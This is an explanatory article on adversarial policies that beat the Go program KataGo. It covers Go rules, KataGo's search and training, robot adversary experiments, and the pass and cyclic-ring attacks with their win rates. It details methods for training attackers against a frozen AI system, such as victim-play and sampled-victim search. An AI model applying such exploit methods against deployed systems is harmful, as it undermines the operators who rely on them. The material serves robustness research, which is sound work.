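# Adversarial policies that defeat superhuman Go programs, and what a strong playing style does not reveal

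## What is a superhuman Go program, and how does it choose a move?

KataGo is a free, open-source program that plays the board game Go far better than any human. In 2022, researchers at MIT, the University of California, Berkeley and the research organisation FAR AI trained a second program solely to beat it. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) reported that this second program won nearly all of its games against KataGo, mostly by capturing one large ring of stones, but lost to human amateurs. It made only legal moves. The result is puzzling because a player who can beat a champion can normally beat a club player too. Explaining it requires some of the rules of Go, a description of how KataGo chooses a move, and the scale on which Go players measure strength.

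Until 2015 the best Go programs played at the level of a good amateur, because there are too many possible moves to search exhaustively and nobody had found a simple formula for which side stands better. DeepMind's AlphaGo used neural networks to get around both problems. It beat Lee Sedol, a leading professional, by four games to one in 2016, and Ke Jie, then ranked first in the world, in 2017. Later that year DeepMind presented a stronger version trained without any human games. Other groups rebuilt the method from DeepMind's publications, including Facebook (ELF OpenGo) and a volunteer project (Leela Zero). David Wu, then at the trading firm Jane Street, developed KataGo. Wu (2019) reported in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* that KataGo overtook ELF OpenGo after 19 days of training on at most 28 graphics processors (GPUs), using about a fiftieth of ELF OpenGo's computation.

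### The rules

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the intersections, or points, of a 19-by-19 grid. Black starts. Stones do not move once placed, but they can be captured and removed from the board. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines, not diagonally, form a group and can only be captured together.

An empty point next to a group is a liberty of that group. A single stone has four liberties in the middle of the board, three at the edge and two in the corner. When a player fills the last liberty of an opponent's group, they remove the whole group from the board, however large it is. A group with one liberty is in atari. This resembles check in chess, except that the owner may give up the stones and play somewhere more valuable.

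Under the rules in *The game of Go* (Tromp and Taylor, 2014), a player places a stone, then removes any opposing groups without liberties, then removes any of their own. The two corner positions below show why this order matters. X is Black, O is White, a dot is an empty point, and the corner of the board is at the top left of each diagram.

```
  one eye        two eyes

  . O X          . O . O X
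  O O X          O O O O X
  X X .          X X X X .
```

On the left, White's three stones have a single liberty, the corner point. When Black plays there, neither the new black stone nor White's group has a liberty, but White's stones are removed first. Black's stone then has two empty neighbours and stays. On the right, White's six stones enclose two separate empty points. If Black plays in the corner, White's group still has its other liberty, so the black stone is removed instead. The same happens at the other point, so Black could capture the group only by filling both points at once.

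Go players call such an enclosed point an eye. A group with two eyes is alive, meaning the opponent cannot capture it unless its owner fills an eye. A group that can neither make two eyes nor escape is usually dead, though it can survive by capturing one of the groups around it first. In such a capturing race, each player fills the other's liberties and whoever runs out first loses the stones, so players have to count liberties.

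A ko is a shape in which the players could take turns capturing a single stone forever. The Tromp-Taylor rules prevent this by forbidding any move that recreates an earlier position of the whole board, a rule called positional superko. A player who has just lost a stone in a ko must therefore play elsewhere before recapturing, preferably making a threat that the opponent has to answer.

A player may also pass, and two passes in a row end the game. Under area scoring, each side then gets one point for every stone it has on the board and one for every empty point in a region that touches only its own stones. White receives a few extra points, called komi, to make up for moving second. Wang and colleagues used a komi of 6.5, and the half point rules out ties.

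Human players usually end a game with a step that computers generally leave out. Both players declare the game finished, try to agree on which stones belong to whom, and play on if they disagree, as Eric Jang, a robotics researcher who rebuilt AlphaGo during a sabbatical, describes in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Eric Jang* (2026). Suppose Black has walled off a corner of forty points with one hopeless white stone inside it. Two humans would remove the stone and give Black the forty points. Tromp and Taylor permit this only as an optional amendment. Without it, the white stone stays on the board until Black captures it. Every empty point in the corner then connects to both colours, so Black scores nothing for those points and White scores one for the stone. To avoid this, Black must play the few moves needed to capture the stone before passing. These moves don't lower Black's score under area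 scoring, because a stone in one's own territory is worth as much as the empty point it covers.

Wang and colleagues played their games under KataGo's own variant of these rules. The only difference is that, at the end of the game, the computer removes enemy stones from pass-alive areas, which are areas that an algorithm can prove safe even if their owner passes for the rest of the game. Wu had trained KataGo under many combinations of rules, none more common than this variant, giving the network the current rules as part of its input. He estimated for Wang and colleagues that the variant supplied between a few percent and perhaps 20 percent of the training data.

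### From a position to a move

KataGo has two main parts, a neural network that evaluates a single position and a search that applies the network to many possible continuations.

The network is a long series of arithmetic operations with tens of millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, whose values are set by training. Its input describes the board point by point. In the 2019 version, Wu supplied 18 yes-or-no features for each point, including whether a stone is there and whose it is, whether that stone has one, two or three liberties, where the last five moves were played, and which areas are pass-alive. Other features mark stones that could be captured in a ladder, a chase in which each move puts the fleeing group back in atari. No feature gives a liberty count above three or the number of eyes, so the network has to derive these from the layout of the stones.

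The network uses this input to compute two outputs that matter for play. The policy head gives a probability for every legal move, including the pass, and the value head estimates the chance of winning. Wu added outputs that predict the final score and the final owner of each point, mainly because they speed up training. A program could simply play the move with the highest policy probability. Many of the experiments on KataGo include a victim that does roughly this, which researchers describe as playing without search.

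Normally KataGo searches first. Its method, Monte Carlo tree search, grows a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. Each step, or playout, starts at the current position and walks down the tree, choosing at every branch the move c with the highest value of

V(c) + 1.1 × P(c) × √N / (1 + n(c))

Here V(c) is the average evaluation of all positions examined beyond move c, P(c) is the probability from the policy head, n(c) is the number of playouts that have gone through c, and N is the total number of playouts for all the moves at that branch. The first term favours moves with good average evaluations, and the second favours moves that the policy head rates highly and that have had few playouts. When the walk reaches a position outside the tree, the program adds it, has the network evaluate it, and updates the averages along the path with the result.

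Suppose that after 100 playouts, move A has a policy probability of 0.6, an average value of 0.55 and 80 playouts, while move B has a probability of 0.3, an average value of 0.50 and 20 playouts. The formula gives about 0.63 for A and 0.66 for B, so the next playout goes to B, even though A has the higher average value. A third move, C, has a policy probability of 0.001 and no playouts. KataGo estimates the value of an unexamined move as the value of the current position minus a deduction, so the formula gives C about 0.36. If nothing else changed, the search would first try C after about 30,000 playouts. Search can therefore correct the policy head, but if the policy head gives a move almost no probability, the correction may come very late or not at all.

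On the opponent's turns, the program applies the same formula from the opponent's side, using probabilities from the same network. The search tree therefore mostly contains replies that KataGo's own network rates as likely. This is a sensible model of an opponent who plays similarly to KataGo.

KataGo examines a set number of positions, called visits, before each move, then normally plays the move that received the most playouts. One visit amounts to no search. Wu's rating games against other programs used 1,600 visits. Wang and colleagues note that ten million visits take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

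### How the network learns

Where do the policy and value estimates come from? KataGo starts from random play, sees no human games, and learns from games against itself. In this self-play both sides use the current network together with the search. For each position that the program records, training adjusts the weights so as to reduce a sum of errors, whose main part is

−1.5 × log(probability given to the actual result) − Σ π(m) × log p(m)

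The first term is larger when the value head gave a lower probability to the game's actual result. In the second term, p(m) is the policy head's probability for move m, and π(m) is the share of the search's playouts that went to m, after some pruning. This term is smallest when p and π agree, so the policy head learns to reproduce in one step what the search needed hundreds of playouts to find. Because the search generally plays better than the policy head alone, copying it improves the policy, which in turn improves the search in the next round of games.

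The head that predicts the result learns more slowly than the head that suggests moves, because a game yields many searched moves but only one result, and a loss does not show which part of the board was responsible. Wu therefore had KataGo run a full search (600 playouts at first, 1,000 later) on only a quarter of its turns and a quick search on the rest, which produced more games, and so more results, for the same computation. Predicting who will own each point at the end of the game also helps, since an error in that prediction can be traced to a particular region. In a test run of about two days, KataGo needed 1.65 times as much training to reach the same strength without the ownership and score predictions.

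Self-play also includes measures to keep training from becoming too narrow. Wu added random noise to the policy at the start of each full search and required a minimum number of playouts for moves that the noise had brought up. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) reports that the official training run starts 14 percent of its games from custom positions that self-play rarely reaches. Wu's 19-day run produced 4.2 million games, and Wang and colleagues estimate that the strongest network of 2022 was trained with some 57 million games and the equivalent of at least 15,881 days of work on a single GPU.

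Researchers had decent reasons to expect self-play training to leave few weaknesses. Each network faces an equally strong opponent that plays to win, and idealised versions of self-play provably converge to a strategy no opponent can exploit. Real training has no such guarantee. It reduces errors on positions from the network's own games, and misjudging positions that hardly ever occur in those games adds almost nothing to the total error.

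### Measuring strength

Go players and programmers express strength as an Elo rating. If one player's rating is d points above another's, the higher-rated player's expected share of wins is 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)). Equal ratings give 50 percent, a gap of 100 points gives 64 percent, 200 gives 76, 400 gives 91 and 800 gives 99. The same formula can be used to estimate a rating gap from match results. KataGo won 239 of 400 games against ELF OpenGo at 1,600 playouts per move, just under 60 percent, and Wu converted this into a lead of 69 points.

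KataGo's margin over humans is harder to measure because top professionals have played few serious games against it. Wang and colleagues built a chain of comparisons from the highest human rating on goratings.org to the 2022 network without search.

| Player | Estimated Elo | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Best human in 2022 | 3845 | goratings.org |
| ELF OpenGo, prototype, 80,000 visits | 4245 | assumed to beat the best human at least 90% of the time |
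| ELF OpenGo, final version, 80,000 visits | 4395 | 150 points stronger than the prototype |
| KataGo's best 2019 network, 80,000 visits | 4395 | slightly better than ELF OpenGo at 1,600 visits |
| The same network, 1,600 visits | 3561 | 834 points lower, by extrapolation |
| KataGo's 2022 network, no search | 2738 | won 27 of 3,200 games against the line above |

Without search, the 2022 network has a rating of 2738, the level of a weak professional. Searching with 8 playouts per move adds about 325 points, and 512 playouts add about 1,762, for a rating of 4500. By this estimate, the network becomes superhuman above 128 playouts. Tseng and colleagues later put the threshold at 64 visits for newer networks. At 64 visits, they estimated the December 2023 network's rating at 3951 and the May 2024 network's at 3967, compared with a human record of 3877. They calculated both ratings relative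 to the 2022 network without search, so both depend on its rating of 2738.

The only human games in this chain are twenty that ELF OpenGo's prototype played against four professionals from the world's top thirty. The prototype won them all, and the assumed win rate of 90 percent is based on that result. Wang and colleagues concede that the statistics do not fully justify this figure, because twenty wins out of twenty are also compatible with a true win rate of about 83 percent. Assuming 83 percent instead would lower every program's rating in the table by something over 100 points and put the December 2023 network at 64 visits just below the human record. Doubling the visits once would more than make up for this. A separate check also gave a plausible result. A slightly older KataGo network, playing without search on the online server KGS, ranked among players from the European top hundred.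 However, people play less carefully there than in tournaments, and some may consult a program.

The exact threshold matters little for most of the attacks on KataGo, because the researchers also tested them at far higher settings. The 2022 network has a rating of about 5124 at 4,096 visits, according to figures from Tseng and colleagues. Taken literally, its lead over the highest human rating means that the best player in history would beat it in about one game in 1,300. Nobody has tested this kind of figure against humans, and it depends on a lead over other programs carrying over to games against people.

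### Adversary and victim

Wang and colleagues call the program under attack the victim and the agent they train to beat it the adversary. A victim is one particular network, usually KataGo's, playing with a stated number of visits. Its weights stay fixed, so losing doesn't change how it plays, and a trick that works once can work again. The adversary learns only from games against that victim and, like any Go player, can either place a stone or pass on its turn.

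Anyone with enough computing power could train KataGo for longer and beat the older network simply by playing better Go, so a win alone does not count as an attack. Wang and colleagues therefore looked for non-transitivity, a circle of results like that in rock-paper-scissors. Their adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats human amateurs, and the amateurs beat the adversary. Elo ratings cannot represent this circle, because each player would need a higher rating than the one it beats. Ratings still describe how victims fare in ordinary games, but an adversary is better measured by its win rate against a named victim at a stated number of visits.

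## How can a weak player be trained to beat a strong one?

The method that Wang and colleagues used against KataGo grew out of research on simulated robots. Researchers already knew that a tiny, carefully chosen change to a photograph could make an image classifier mislabel it, and that similar changes to the images a game-playing network receives could make it play badly. Few attackers can make such changes in practice. A pedestrian, for example, cannot edit the images from a self-driving car's camera but can choose where to stand. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues asked in *Adversarial Policies* (2019) whether an attacker could do similar damage only by acting in the same environment as the victim.

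### Robots that win by falling over

The victims in this study were networks that controlled human-shaped or four-legged robots in a physics simulator. Another research group had trained them by self-play for between 680 million and 1.36 billion time steps. The contests were a runner trying to get past a blocker, a penalty shoot-out, and sumo wrestling with either kind of robot. Each network received the positions of its own joints and its opponent's.

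Gleave and colleagues froze the victim's weights, which made the victim part of the adversary's environment, like the floor or the ball. This turned the two-player game into a one-player problem that standard reinforcement learning can handle. The adversary received a reward for winning and a penalty for losing or drawing, with nothing extra for running, kicking or blocking well. It could observe the victim's actions but not its weights or internal activity. Training took 20 million time steps, or about eight hours on four processor cores. This was less than 3 percent of the time steps needed to train the victims.

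In the blocking game, the adversary won 86 percent of the time against the runner, while the runner's ordinary opponent won 47 percent. The adversary lay contorted on the ground and never stood up, and the runner fell over without touching it.

To check whether any sufficiently strange opponent would have this effect, the researchers also tested an opponent that moved at random and one that lay limp. Both won less than 1 percent of games in the blocking and sumo contests. In the penalty shoot-out they won 30 to 50 percent, so results from that game are weaker evidence that the adversary's particular behaviour matters.

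In a second test, the researchers hid the adversary from the runner by replacing the part of the runner's input that describes its opponent with a fixed, typical starting position. This hurt the runner in normal games, where the blocker's share of wins rose from 47 to 78 percent, but against the adversary the blinded runner won 99 percent of the time. The runner had therefore been falling because of how its own network reacted to seeing the adversary's body, not because the body was a real obstacle. Recordings of the network's internal activity fit this explanation, since the adversary produced patterns even less like those of normal games than random movement did.

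The attack was weaker where the adversary had less freedom. The adversary did much worse in the four-legged version of sumo, where 15 numbers describe its joint positions, than in the human-shaped version, where 24 do. Its freedom was limited even in human-shaped sumo, where a wrestler that falls over loses, so it learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88 percent of games while trying to tackle it. Against the other two victims, the adversary won 62 and 45 percent of games, fewer than the best ordinary opponents won.

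Gleave and colleagues also tried to repair the runner by training it further against the adversary. This cut the adversary's win rate from 87 to around 10 percent. They then trained a new adversary against the repaired runner, and the new adversary won at least as often as the first one had. It lay where the runner would trip over it, a method that required physical contact, unlike the first adversary's.

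These results left open whether a very strong player would have the same weakness. The simulated robots move far worse than people do, whereas KataGo was far better at Go than any human. A slightly wrong movement can make a running robot lose its balance, but a Go program chooses among separate moves and can usually play a slightly inferior one without losing the game. It can also look ahead to catch mistakes before it moves, while the robots act directly on the output of their networks.

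### Learning from games against a frozen program

Wang and colleagues combined the idea of a frozen victim with KataGo's own training method. They allowed themselves gray-box access, meaning they could run the victim's network on any position but not read its weights. KataGo's weights are public, but by not using them, the researchers showed what an attacker could do with any program they can run, even if its inner workings are secret.

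In ordinary self-play, KataGo learns from both sides of each game. Wang and colleagues use a version they call victim-play, in which the adversary plays against a frozen copy of KataGo, the victim, and learns only from positions where it is the adversary's turn. Training on the victim's turns as well would teach the adversary to imitate KataGo. Otherwise the training works like KataGo's own.

The search needed a bigger change. KataGo's search uses its own network to predict the opponent's replies, but the adversary's network would predict KataGo's moves poorly. The adversary's search therefore uses KataGo's network on KataGo's turns.

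Suppose the adversary is considering a move that sets a trap. The victim can make a sound reply, which would leave the adversary with a 5 percent chance of winning, or a blunder, which would leave the adversary with a 95 percent chance. The victim's policy head gives the blunder a probability of 97 percent and the sound reply 3 percent.

- **Ordinary search** chooses the reply that its formula rates as best for the opponent. Once it has tried both replies, it sends most further playouts to the sound one. The estimated value of the trap falls towards 5 percent, and the program looks for a different move.
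- **Adversarial search** draws the reply at random from the victim's policy head. On average, 97 out of 100 playouts follow the blunder, however badly it turns out for the victim. The estimated value of the trap settles at about 0.97 × 0.95 + 0.03 × 0.05, or 92 percent, and the adversary plays it.

On its own turns, the adversary still uses KataGo's formula to choose which move to explore. The formula's averages and playout counts exclude positions where the victim is to move, unless the game has ended there. The adversary's network never trains on such positions, so its evaluations of them would be of little use.

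Wang and colleagues call this search A-MCTS-S, where S stands for "sample". It is a very good model of a victim that plays without search. Its one small inaccuracy is that it does not average the policy over rotated and reflected copies of the board, as KataGo does. A variant that does this, using up to eight times the computation, brought no improvement. A-MCTS-S underestimates a victim that does search, because it predicts moves from the victim's policy head alone and leaves out the search that could correct them.

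The recursive variant, A-MCTS-R, corrects this. At each of the victim's turns in a playout, it runs a full search like the victim's and follows the move that search selects. The compute required grows in proportion to the victim's visits, so simulating a victim with 4,096 visits would take thousands of times more compute for every adversary move. The researchers trained their main adversaries with A-MCTS-S and used A-MCTS-R to test how much a more accurate model of the victim would help.

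The adversary's network starts with random weights, which makes it more likely to try moves that no sensible player would consider. Starting from a copy of the victim would have required access to the victim's weights and might have produced only a slightly better Go player. The network is also small, and uses about a fiftieth of the arithmetic that the 2022 KataGo network needs to evaluate a position.

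An adversary that starts out playing randomly loses practically every game against KataGo, so it gets little information about which moves were better. KataGo's additional training targets, such as who ends up owning each point, help because the adversary can learn from them even in a lost game. The adversary can also train on a curriculum, a series of increasingly strong opponents. KataGo's developers publish networks from every stage of its training, so the adversary can begin with a weak one and move on to the next once it wins more than half of its games.

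For their first attack, Wang and colleagues trained the adversary against six KataGo networks in turn, all playing without search. The earliest came from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training, and the last was the strongest of 2022. A later, longer curriculum began with a much weaker network. After reaching the 2022 network, it increased the victim's search in steps from 1 to 131,072 visits. From 2 visits onwards, the adversary had to win 75 percent of its games to advance. Games take more computation as the victim searches more, so the final steps used a large share of the total.

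In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Bard and colleagues (2022), mostly at DeepMind, developed a very similar attack to measure a player's exploitability. This is roughly how much the player loses to the best response, the strategy that does best against that player. Nobody can compute a best response in Go, but any opponent trained against the player gives a lower bound on exploitability, because the best response must do at least as well. In small games where the exact exploitability is known, the method usually found about 95 percent of it or more.

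Their Go victim was a replica of AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo, and normally ran 800 search simulations per move. Like A-MCTS-S, the adversary's search used only the victim's policy head to predict its replies. An adversary trained directly against the full-strength victim won roughly 20 percent of its games. An adversary trained with a curriculum, in which the victim started at one simulation per move and rose in stages to 800, won around 90 percent. Wang and colleagues interpret the same results as a 90 percent win rate against the victim without search and 65 percent against it at 800 simulations.

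Timbers and colleagues also compared two versions of AlphaZero that trained the value head differently. One version won about 77 percent of their games against each other. But when the researchers trained an adversary against each version without a curriculum, the stronger version lost about 40 percent of its games and the weaker one only about 20 percent. This is only one pair of programs, and an adversary's win rate is a lower bound on exploitability that depends on how well the adversary learned, but the comparison shows that the program with the better head-to-head record can be the easier one to exploit.

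In both studies the attacker plays against a frozen victim, makes legal moves and can query the victim's network. The studies differ in what they can establish about superhuman play. The AlphaZero replica is private and had never played a human or KataGo, so Wang and colleagues estimated its strength through several chains of other programs. Their estimates ranged from 3174, around the world's top 300, to 3813, just below the best human. Another chain put it slightly above Lee Sedol. KataGo is public, so anyone could download it, check the result and raise the number of visits.

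### The first attack: getting KataGo to pass

The first adversary that Wang and colleagues trained, the pass-adversary, beats KataGo by getting it to pass too early. The adversary secures a small area in one corner and leaves some stones in the much larger area that KataGo controls. A human would say those stones are dead and KataGo is winning easily. KataGo passes, and the adversary then passes too, which ends the game.

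The small position below shows how the scoring then works. KataGo is Black (X) and the adversary is White (O), with a komi of 6.5.

```
  . . . . . . .
  . . O . . . .
  . . . . . . .
  . . . X X X X
  . . . X O O O
  . . . X O . O
  . . . X O O .
```

White's group in the lower right has two eyes and is alive. It is worth nine points, seven for the stones and two for the eyes. The single white stone near the top has no realistic chance of surviving against good play. After two human players removed it, Black would win 40 to 15.5.

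If both players pass now, the computer leaves the stone in place, and neither side scores the 32 empty points around it. Black gets seven points for its seven stones. White gets nine in the corner, one for the stray stone and 6.5 for komi, and wins 16.5 to 7. KataGo's variant of the rules removes enemy stones from pass-alive areas, but this area is not pass-alive, because White would have enough room to build a living group if Black passed for the rest of the game.

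The strongest version of the pass-adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo's 2022 network playing without search. It trained on about 92,000 games for the equivalent of 20.4 days on one GPU, which is 0.13 percent of the compute used to train KataGo. It loses to human amateurs, who take the large area and capture whatever they need to.

KataGo's optional settings for ending games in a more human way do not explain why it passes in a position where passing loses, although one suggestion was that it was following human custom. One of these settings encourages KataGo to pass when the outcome looks settled, but Wang and colleagues had switched them all off, and most of their games used a mode that does not support them.

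They then examined 250 games in more detail. The victim passed and lost in 247 of them, and won the other three, in which it did not pass. After its final move, its value head always gave it a more than 99.5 percent chance of winning. It predicted that it would win by 134.5 points on average, when it was one move away from losing by about 86. Passing would have been reasonable with a real lead of that size, so the victim misjudged the position as well as choosing the wrong move.

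The adversary's much smaller network predicted the final scores of the same games with a typical error of under 2 points, compared with more than 220 for KataGo. So the positions are not inherently too hard for a neural network. Wang and colleagues conjecture that KataGo misjudged them because they look so different from those in the games it had played against itself. The comparison supports this, although the adversary had also had thousands of games to learn what KataGo would do next.

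Much cruder opponents could sometimes exploit the same weakness. A program that places stones at random along the outermost free line won 45 percent of its games as White against the 2022 network when the network played without search. It rarely won as Black, because most of its wins came from komi. An earlier KataGo network, the first in the pass-adversary's curriculum, lost every game it played without search to an opponent that played random legal moves. The trained adversary did considerably better than these programs, winning with either colour and often by more than 50 points.

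These results depended on KataGo playing without search. When it used 8 visits per move, the pass-adversary's win rate fell to about 15 percent. Switching the adversary to A-MCTS-R brought the rate back up to 88 percent, but at 16 visits the adversary won only 8 percent of games, and at 32 or more the attack no longer worked. Letting the adversary search longer made no difference. Search probably protects KataGo because it can test a pass directly. If a playout follows KataGo's pass with a pass by the opponent, the game ends, and the search uses the actual result instead of the value head's estimate. KataGo becomes superhuman somewhere between 64 and 128 visits, so the pass-adversary never beat it at superhuman strength.

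### The scoring objection and the patch

Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) objected in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?* that the adversary in this attack wins only because nobody has removed the dead stones. They argued that KataGo has won by any realistic judgement of the final position.

Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo lost under rules it was using and had trained on. A player who understood them would have captured the stray stones before passing. This is a good answer to the charge that the researchers changed the rules on KataGo. It is weaker evidence that KataGo misunderstands Go itself, because any human referee would have agreed with it about which stones were dead.

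Lan and colleagues used a different method to make Go programs blunder, one that does not depend on scoring. They took positions from real games and added one or two stones that made no practical difference, usually deep inside one player's territory. When they added two, they used one of each colour so that it was still the same player's turn. They used a strong program running 800 simulations to check that each added stone was worth no more than a pass and that the chances of winning had barely changed. The attack succeeded if the target program played well in the original position and made a serious mistake in the altered one.

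Adding two stones to positions from AlphaGo Zero's self-play records made KataGo, at 50 simulations per move, play a losing move in 58 percent of the games tested. Against networks without search, the attack succeeded more than 90 percent of the time. Amateur players looked at examples and agreed in 90 percent of cases that the program's move was obviously inferior. In one example, KataGo could have killed a large white group but saved four of its own stones instead. Its policy head gave the killing move so little probability that 50 simulations were not enough to discover the move's value.

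These mistakes don't involve dead stones or passing, so in that respect they are cleaner evidence than the pass-adversary's wins. But the attacker in this study edits the position, which no opponent in a real game can do. Wang and colleagues point out that the network also receives the recent moves as input, and these now include a pointless move by KataGo itself. Anyone who could choose KataGo's moves would have easier ways to win, such as making it resign. The study shows that positions KataGo badly misjudges lie very close to ordinary ones, but not that an opponent could steer a game into them.

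To test whether passing was the whole problem, Wang and colleagues added a rule to KataGo's code that prevents it from passing while it has a legal move outside its own pass-alive territory. The rule also prevents it from playing inside that territory, where a program that may not pass could fill its own eyes. The pass-adversary lost all 1,600 games against the patched network, which confirms that it had been winning through premature passes.

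The patch made KataGo only slightly weaker in normal play. The patched network won 456 of 1,000 games against the original when neither used search, and 461 when both used 2,048 visits. The patch makes KataGo play on long after a game is decided, which human opponents find frustrating. It also created a new weakness. In a position called a seki, two opposing groups share their last liberties, and whoever plays there first loses their stones. Both players should leave it alone, but the patched KataGo may have no other move available. An adversary trained from the weights of an early KataGo network, instead of random ones, learned to set up this situation. In one such position, the original network passes and wins by 8.5 points, while the patched one plays into the seki and loses by 25.5.

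This trick fails against the original program, so it reveals more about the patch than about KataGo. Wang and colleagues also repeated the attack from random weights, using the longer curriculum and keeping the patch in place throughout. This produced the cyclic adversary, which captures large ring-shaped groups. It beats both the patched and original networks, even when they use search, and never relies on a premature pass.

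## How does the cyclic attack win, and how often?

The cyclic adversary wins by capturing one very large group. It places a small group, KataGo builds a ring around that group, and the adversary surrounds the ring from outside. All the stones in the ring are connected, so the adversary captures either all of them or none.

The sketch below shows an invented position just before the capture. In real games the ring is usually larger and less regular. KataGo is Black (X), the adversary is White (O), and the outer white stones have plenty of liberties beyond the edge of the sketch.

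```
  . O O O O O .
  O X X X X X O
  O X O O O X O
  O X O . O X O
  O X O O O X O
  O X X X X X .
  . O O O O O .
```

Black's ring has 16 stones and one liberty, the gap on the right. The eight white stones inside also have one liberty, the point in the middle. If White moves first, it fills the gap and captures the whole ring. If Black moves first, it plays in the middle, captures the eight white stones and has enough room to make two eyes. Whichever side moves first gets all 25 points of the inner square, so the two outcomes differ by about 50 points.

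Earlier in the game, Black has more ways to save the ring. Black can make two eyes, capture part of the white wall, or connect the ring to black stones outside it. The attack works only if Black neglects all of these until it is too late.

### One game from opening to capture

Kellin Pelrine, a member of the research team and an expert player (6 dan), analysed a typical game. *Game analysis*, a page on the project's website, has the full record. KataGo played Black with the passing patch and 1,600 visits per move. The adversary, a slightly earlier version than the final one, played White with 600 visits.

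White's moves were substandard from the start. By move 9 KataGo estimated its chance of winning at more than 90 percent, and Pelrine agreed that a human in KataGo's position in a serious match would also have had a large advantage. At move 20 White began to build a small square group in one quarter of the board. By normal standards these stones were dead. Elsewhere White mostly played on the second and third lines from the edge, which left the centre to Black. Pelrine suspects this helped White later, because a player who is strong in an area can usually ignore a few enemy moves there safely.

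At move 74 White started using the "dead" stones to set up an encirclement. Over more than a hundred moves, White surrounded Black's stones in the top left, while Black connected them into a closed loop around the white group. Black could have saved the loop at any point during those moves and won by a huge margin.

Black's last chance to save the ring came at move 189. It had straightforward ways to do so, and Pelrine thinks that even someone who had played for only a few months might have found one. Black played elsewhere. The game went on for another 109 moves, and White won by 83.5 points.

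KataGo's neglect of the ring makes sense if it rated the group as safe, since a player who is far ahead has no reason to spend a move on a safe group. In *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a Go player describes the same behaviour in games where people use the trick. The program plays small, rather slack moves elsewhere, like those AlphaGo played when it was well ahead. This doesn't explain why KataGo's network misjudges rings, but the mistake is clearly not in how it handles the end of the game, unlike the one the pass-adversary exploited.

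The attack can also fail. Pelrine looked at ten games that the adversary lost, and in every one the adversary had induced KataGo to build a ring, or a ring with one stone missing. In four of them, the adversary could have captured the ring immediately or on its next turn but let it escape. In the other six, KataGo broke out by capturing some of the surrounding stones or connecting the ring to another group. KataGo may have recognised the danger, but most of these moves would also have been normal for a player finishing off a won game, so it may have saved the ring by accident.

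The final scores are lopsided whichever side wins. The project's page *Cyclic attack* has a sample of games against KataGo at ten million visits. The adversary won six of them by 89.5 to 167.5 points and lost two, by 127.5 and 282.5. The adversary gives up most of the board to set up the ring, so it holds little of the board if the capture fails.

### What KataGo expected

In the games it lost, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99 percent for most of the game. The estimate then collapsed, often only one move before the adversary captured the ring.

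Wang and colleagues measured these errors with the same logarithmic penalty used to train the value head. A forecast of 50 percent receives a penalty of 0.69 whichever side wins, while a player who is 99 percent sure of winning and then loses receives 4.6. In games that the adversary won against KataGo at 4,096 visits, the average penalty was high for most of the game and fell close to its normal self-play level only 40 to 50 moves from the end.

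Some of this confidence was reasonable. Until move 189 of the game above, Black was winning, provided it defended the ring in time. A forecast of 99 percent at move 100 was therefore a fair description of the position but a bad prediction of how KataGo would play it. After the last chance to defend the ring, a high forecast was wrong. The project's home page, *Adversarial policies in Go*, notes that the victim remains confident many moves after it has irreversibly lost.

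In some games the forecast swings wildly. *Game analysis* gives one example in which KataGo played White with 4,096 visits and without the patch:

| Move | KataGo's forecast of its own win |
|---|---|
| 248 | 91% |
| 250 | under 1% |
| 254 | over 99% |
| 266 | under 1% |
| 268 | 99% |
| 272 | under 1% |

The adversary captured the ring at move 273 and won by 140.5 points. The swings happened during a ko fight. The ko threats may have contributed, since each threat and answer delays the capture by two moves, and a search that found the capture on one turn may miss it on the next.

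The adversary's forecasts for the same game changed much more slowly and were less confident. This is unsurprising because its network had trained on about a million games against KataGo networks, including many where the trap failed. KataGo made more extreme forecasts despite having almost no experience of such positions, so its confidence did not indicate that they were unfamiliar.

### How often the attack works

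The final version of the adversary, using 600 visits per move throughout, had these results against KataGo's 2022 network:

| KataGo's visits per move | Passing patch | Games | Adversary's wins | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | yes | 1,048 | 1,048 | 100% |
| 1 (no search) | no | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | yes | 1,052 | 1,007 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | no | 1,000 | 973 | 97.3% |
| 1,000,000 | no | 50 | 41 | 82% |
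| 10,000,000 | no | 50 | 36 | 72% |

The adversary trained only against patched networks but did at least as well against unpatched ones, so it was not exploiting a side effect of the patch.

The two bottom rows are less precise because they cover only 50 games each. A 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 69 to 91 percent at one million visits and from about 58 to 84 percent at ten million. The difference between these two rows could be due to chance, but the fall from 97.3 percent at 4,096 visits is too large to be.

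Ten million visits is far more search than anyone uses in normal play, more than 16,000 times what the adversary used and 125 times the 80,000 visits ELF OpenGo used to beat professionals. KataGo would need over an hour per move on good consumer hardware, so its half of a 306-move game, the shortest in the published sample at this setting, would take more than six days. In *KataGo (40x384) 23689108 playouts*, a user of the Go forum Life in 19x19 reports that analysing a single position with 23.7 million playouts took about four and a half hours on two RTX 2080 Ti graphics cards, with a larger network than the one under attack. At that speed, ten million playouts would take just under two hours.

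Wang and colleagues ran the largest searches on 1,024 parallel threads so that the games would finish in a reasonable time. For a given number of visits, this tends to weaken play because each playout starts without the results of others still running. KataGo with ten million visits might therefore have done somewhat better on a single thread.

The attack also needs a large enough board. In tests against KataGo with 8,192 visits, the adversary built its rings and won games only on boards of at least 12 by 12.

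### Why searching further doesn't save the ring

Search stopped the pass-adversary because it could test a pass directly. It can't test the safety of a ring as easily, because most positions in the search tree come before the capture, and KataGo evaluates them with the same value head that rates the ring as safe. The search gets clear evidence of the danger only when a playout reaches the ring's capture. The earlier the last chance to save the ring comes, the further ahead the search has to look.

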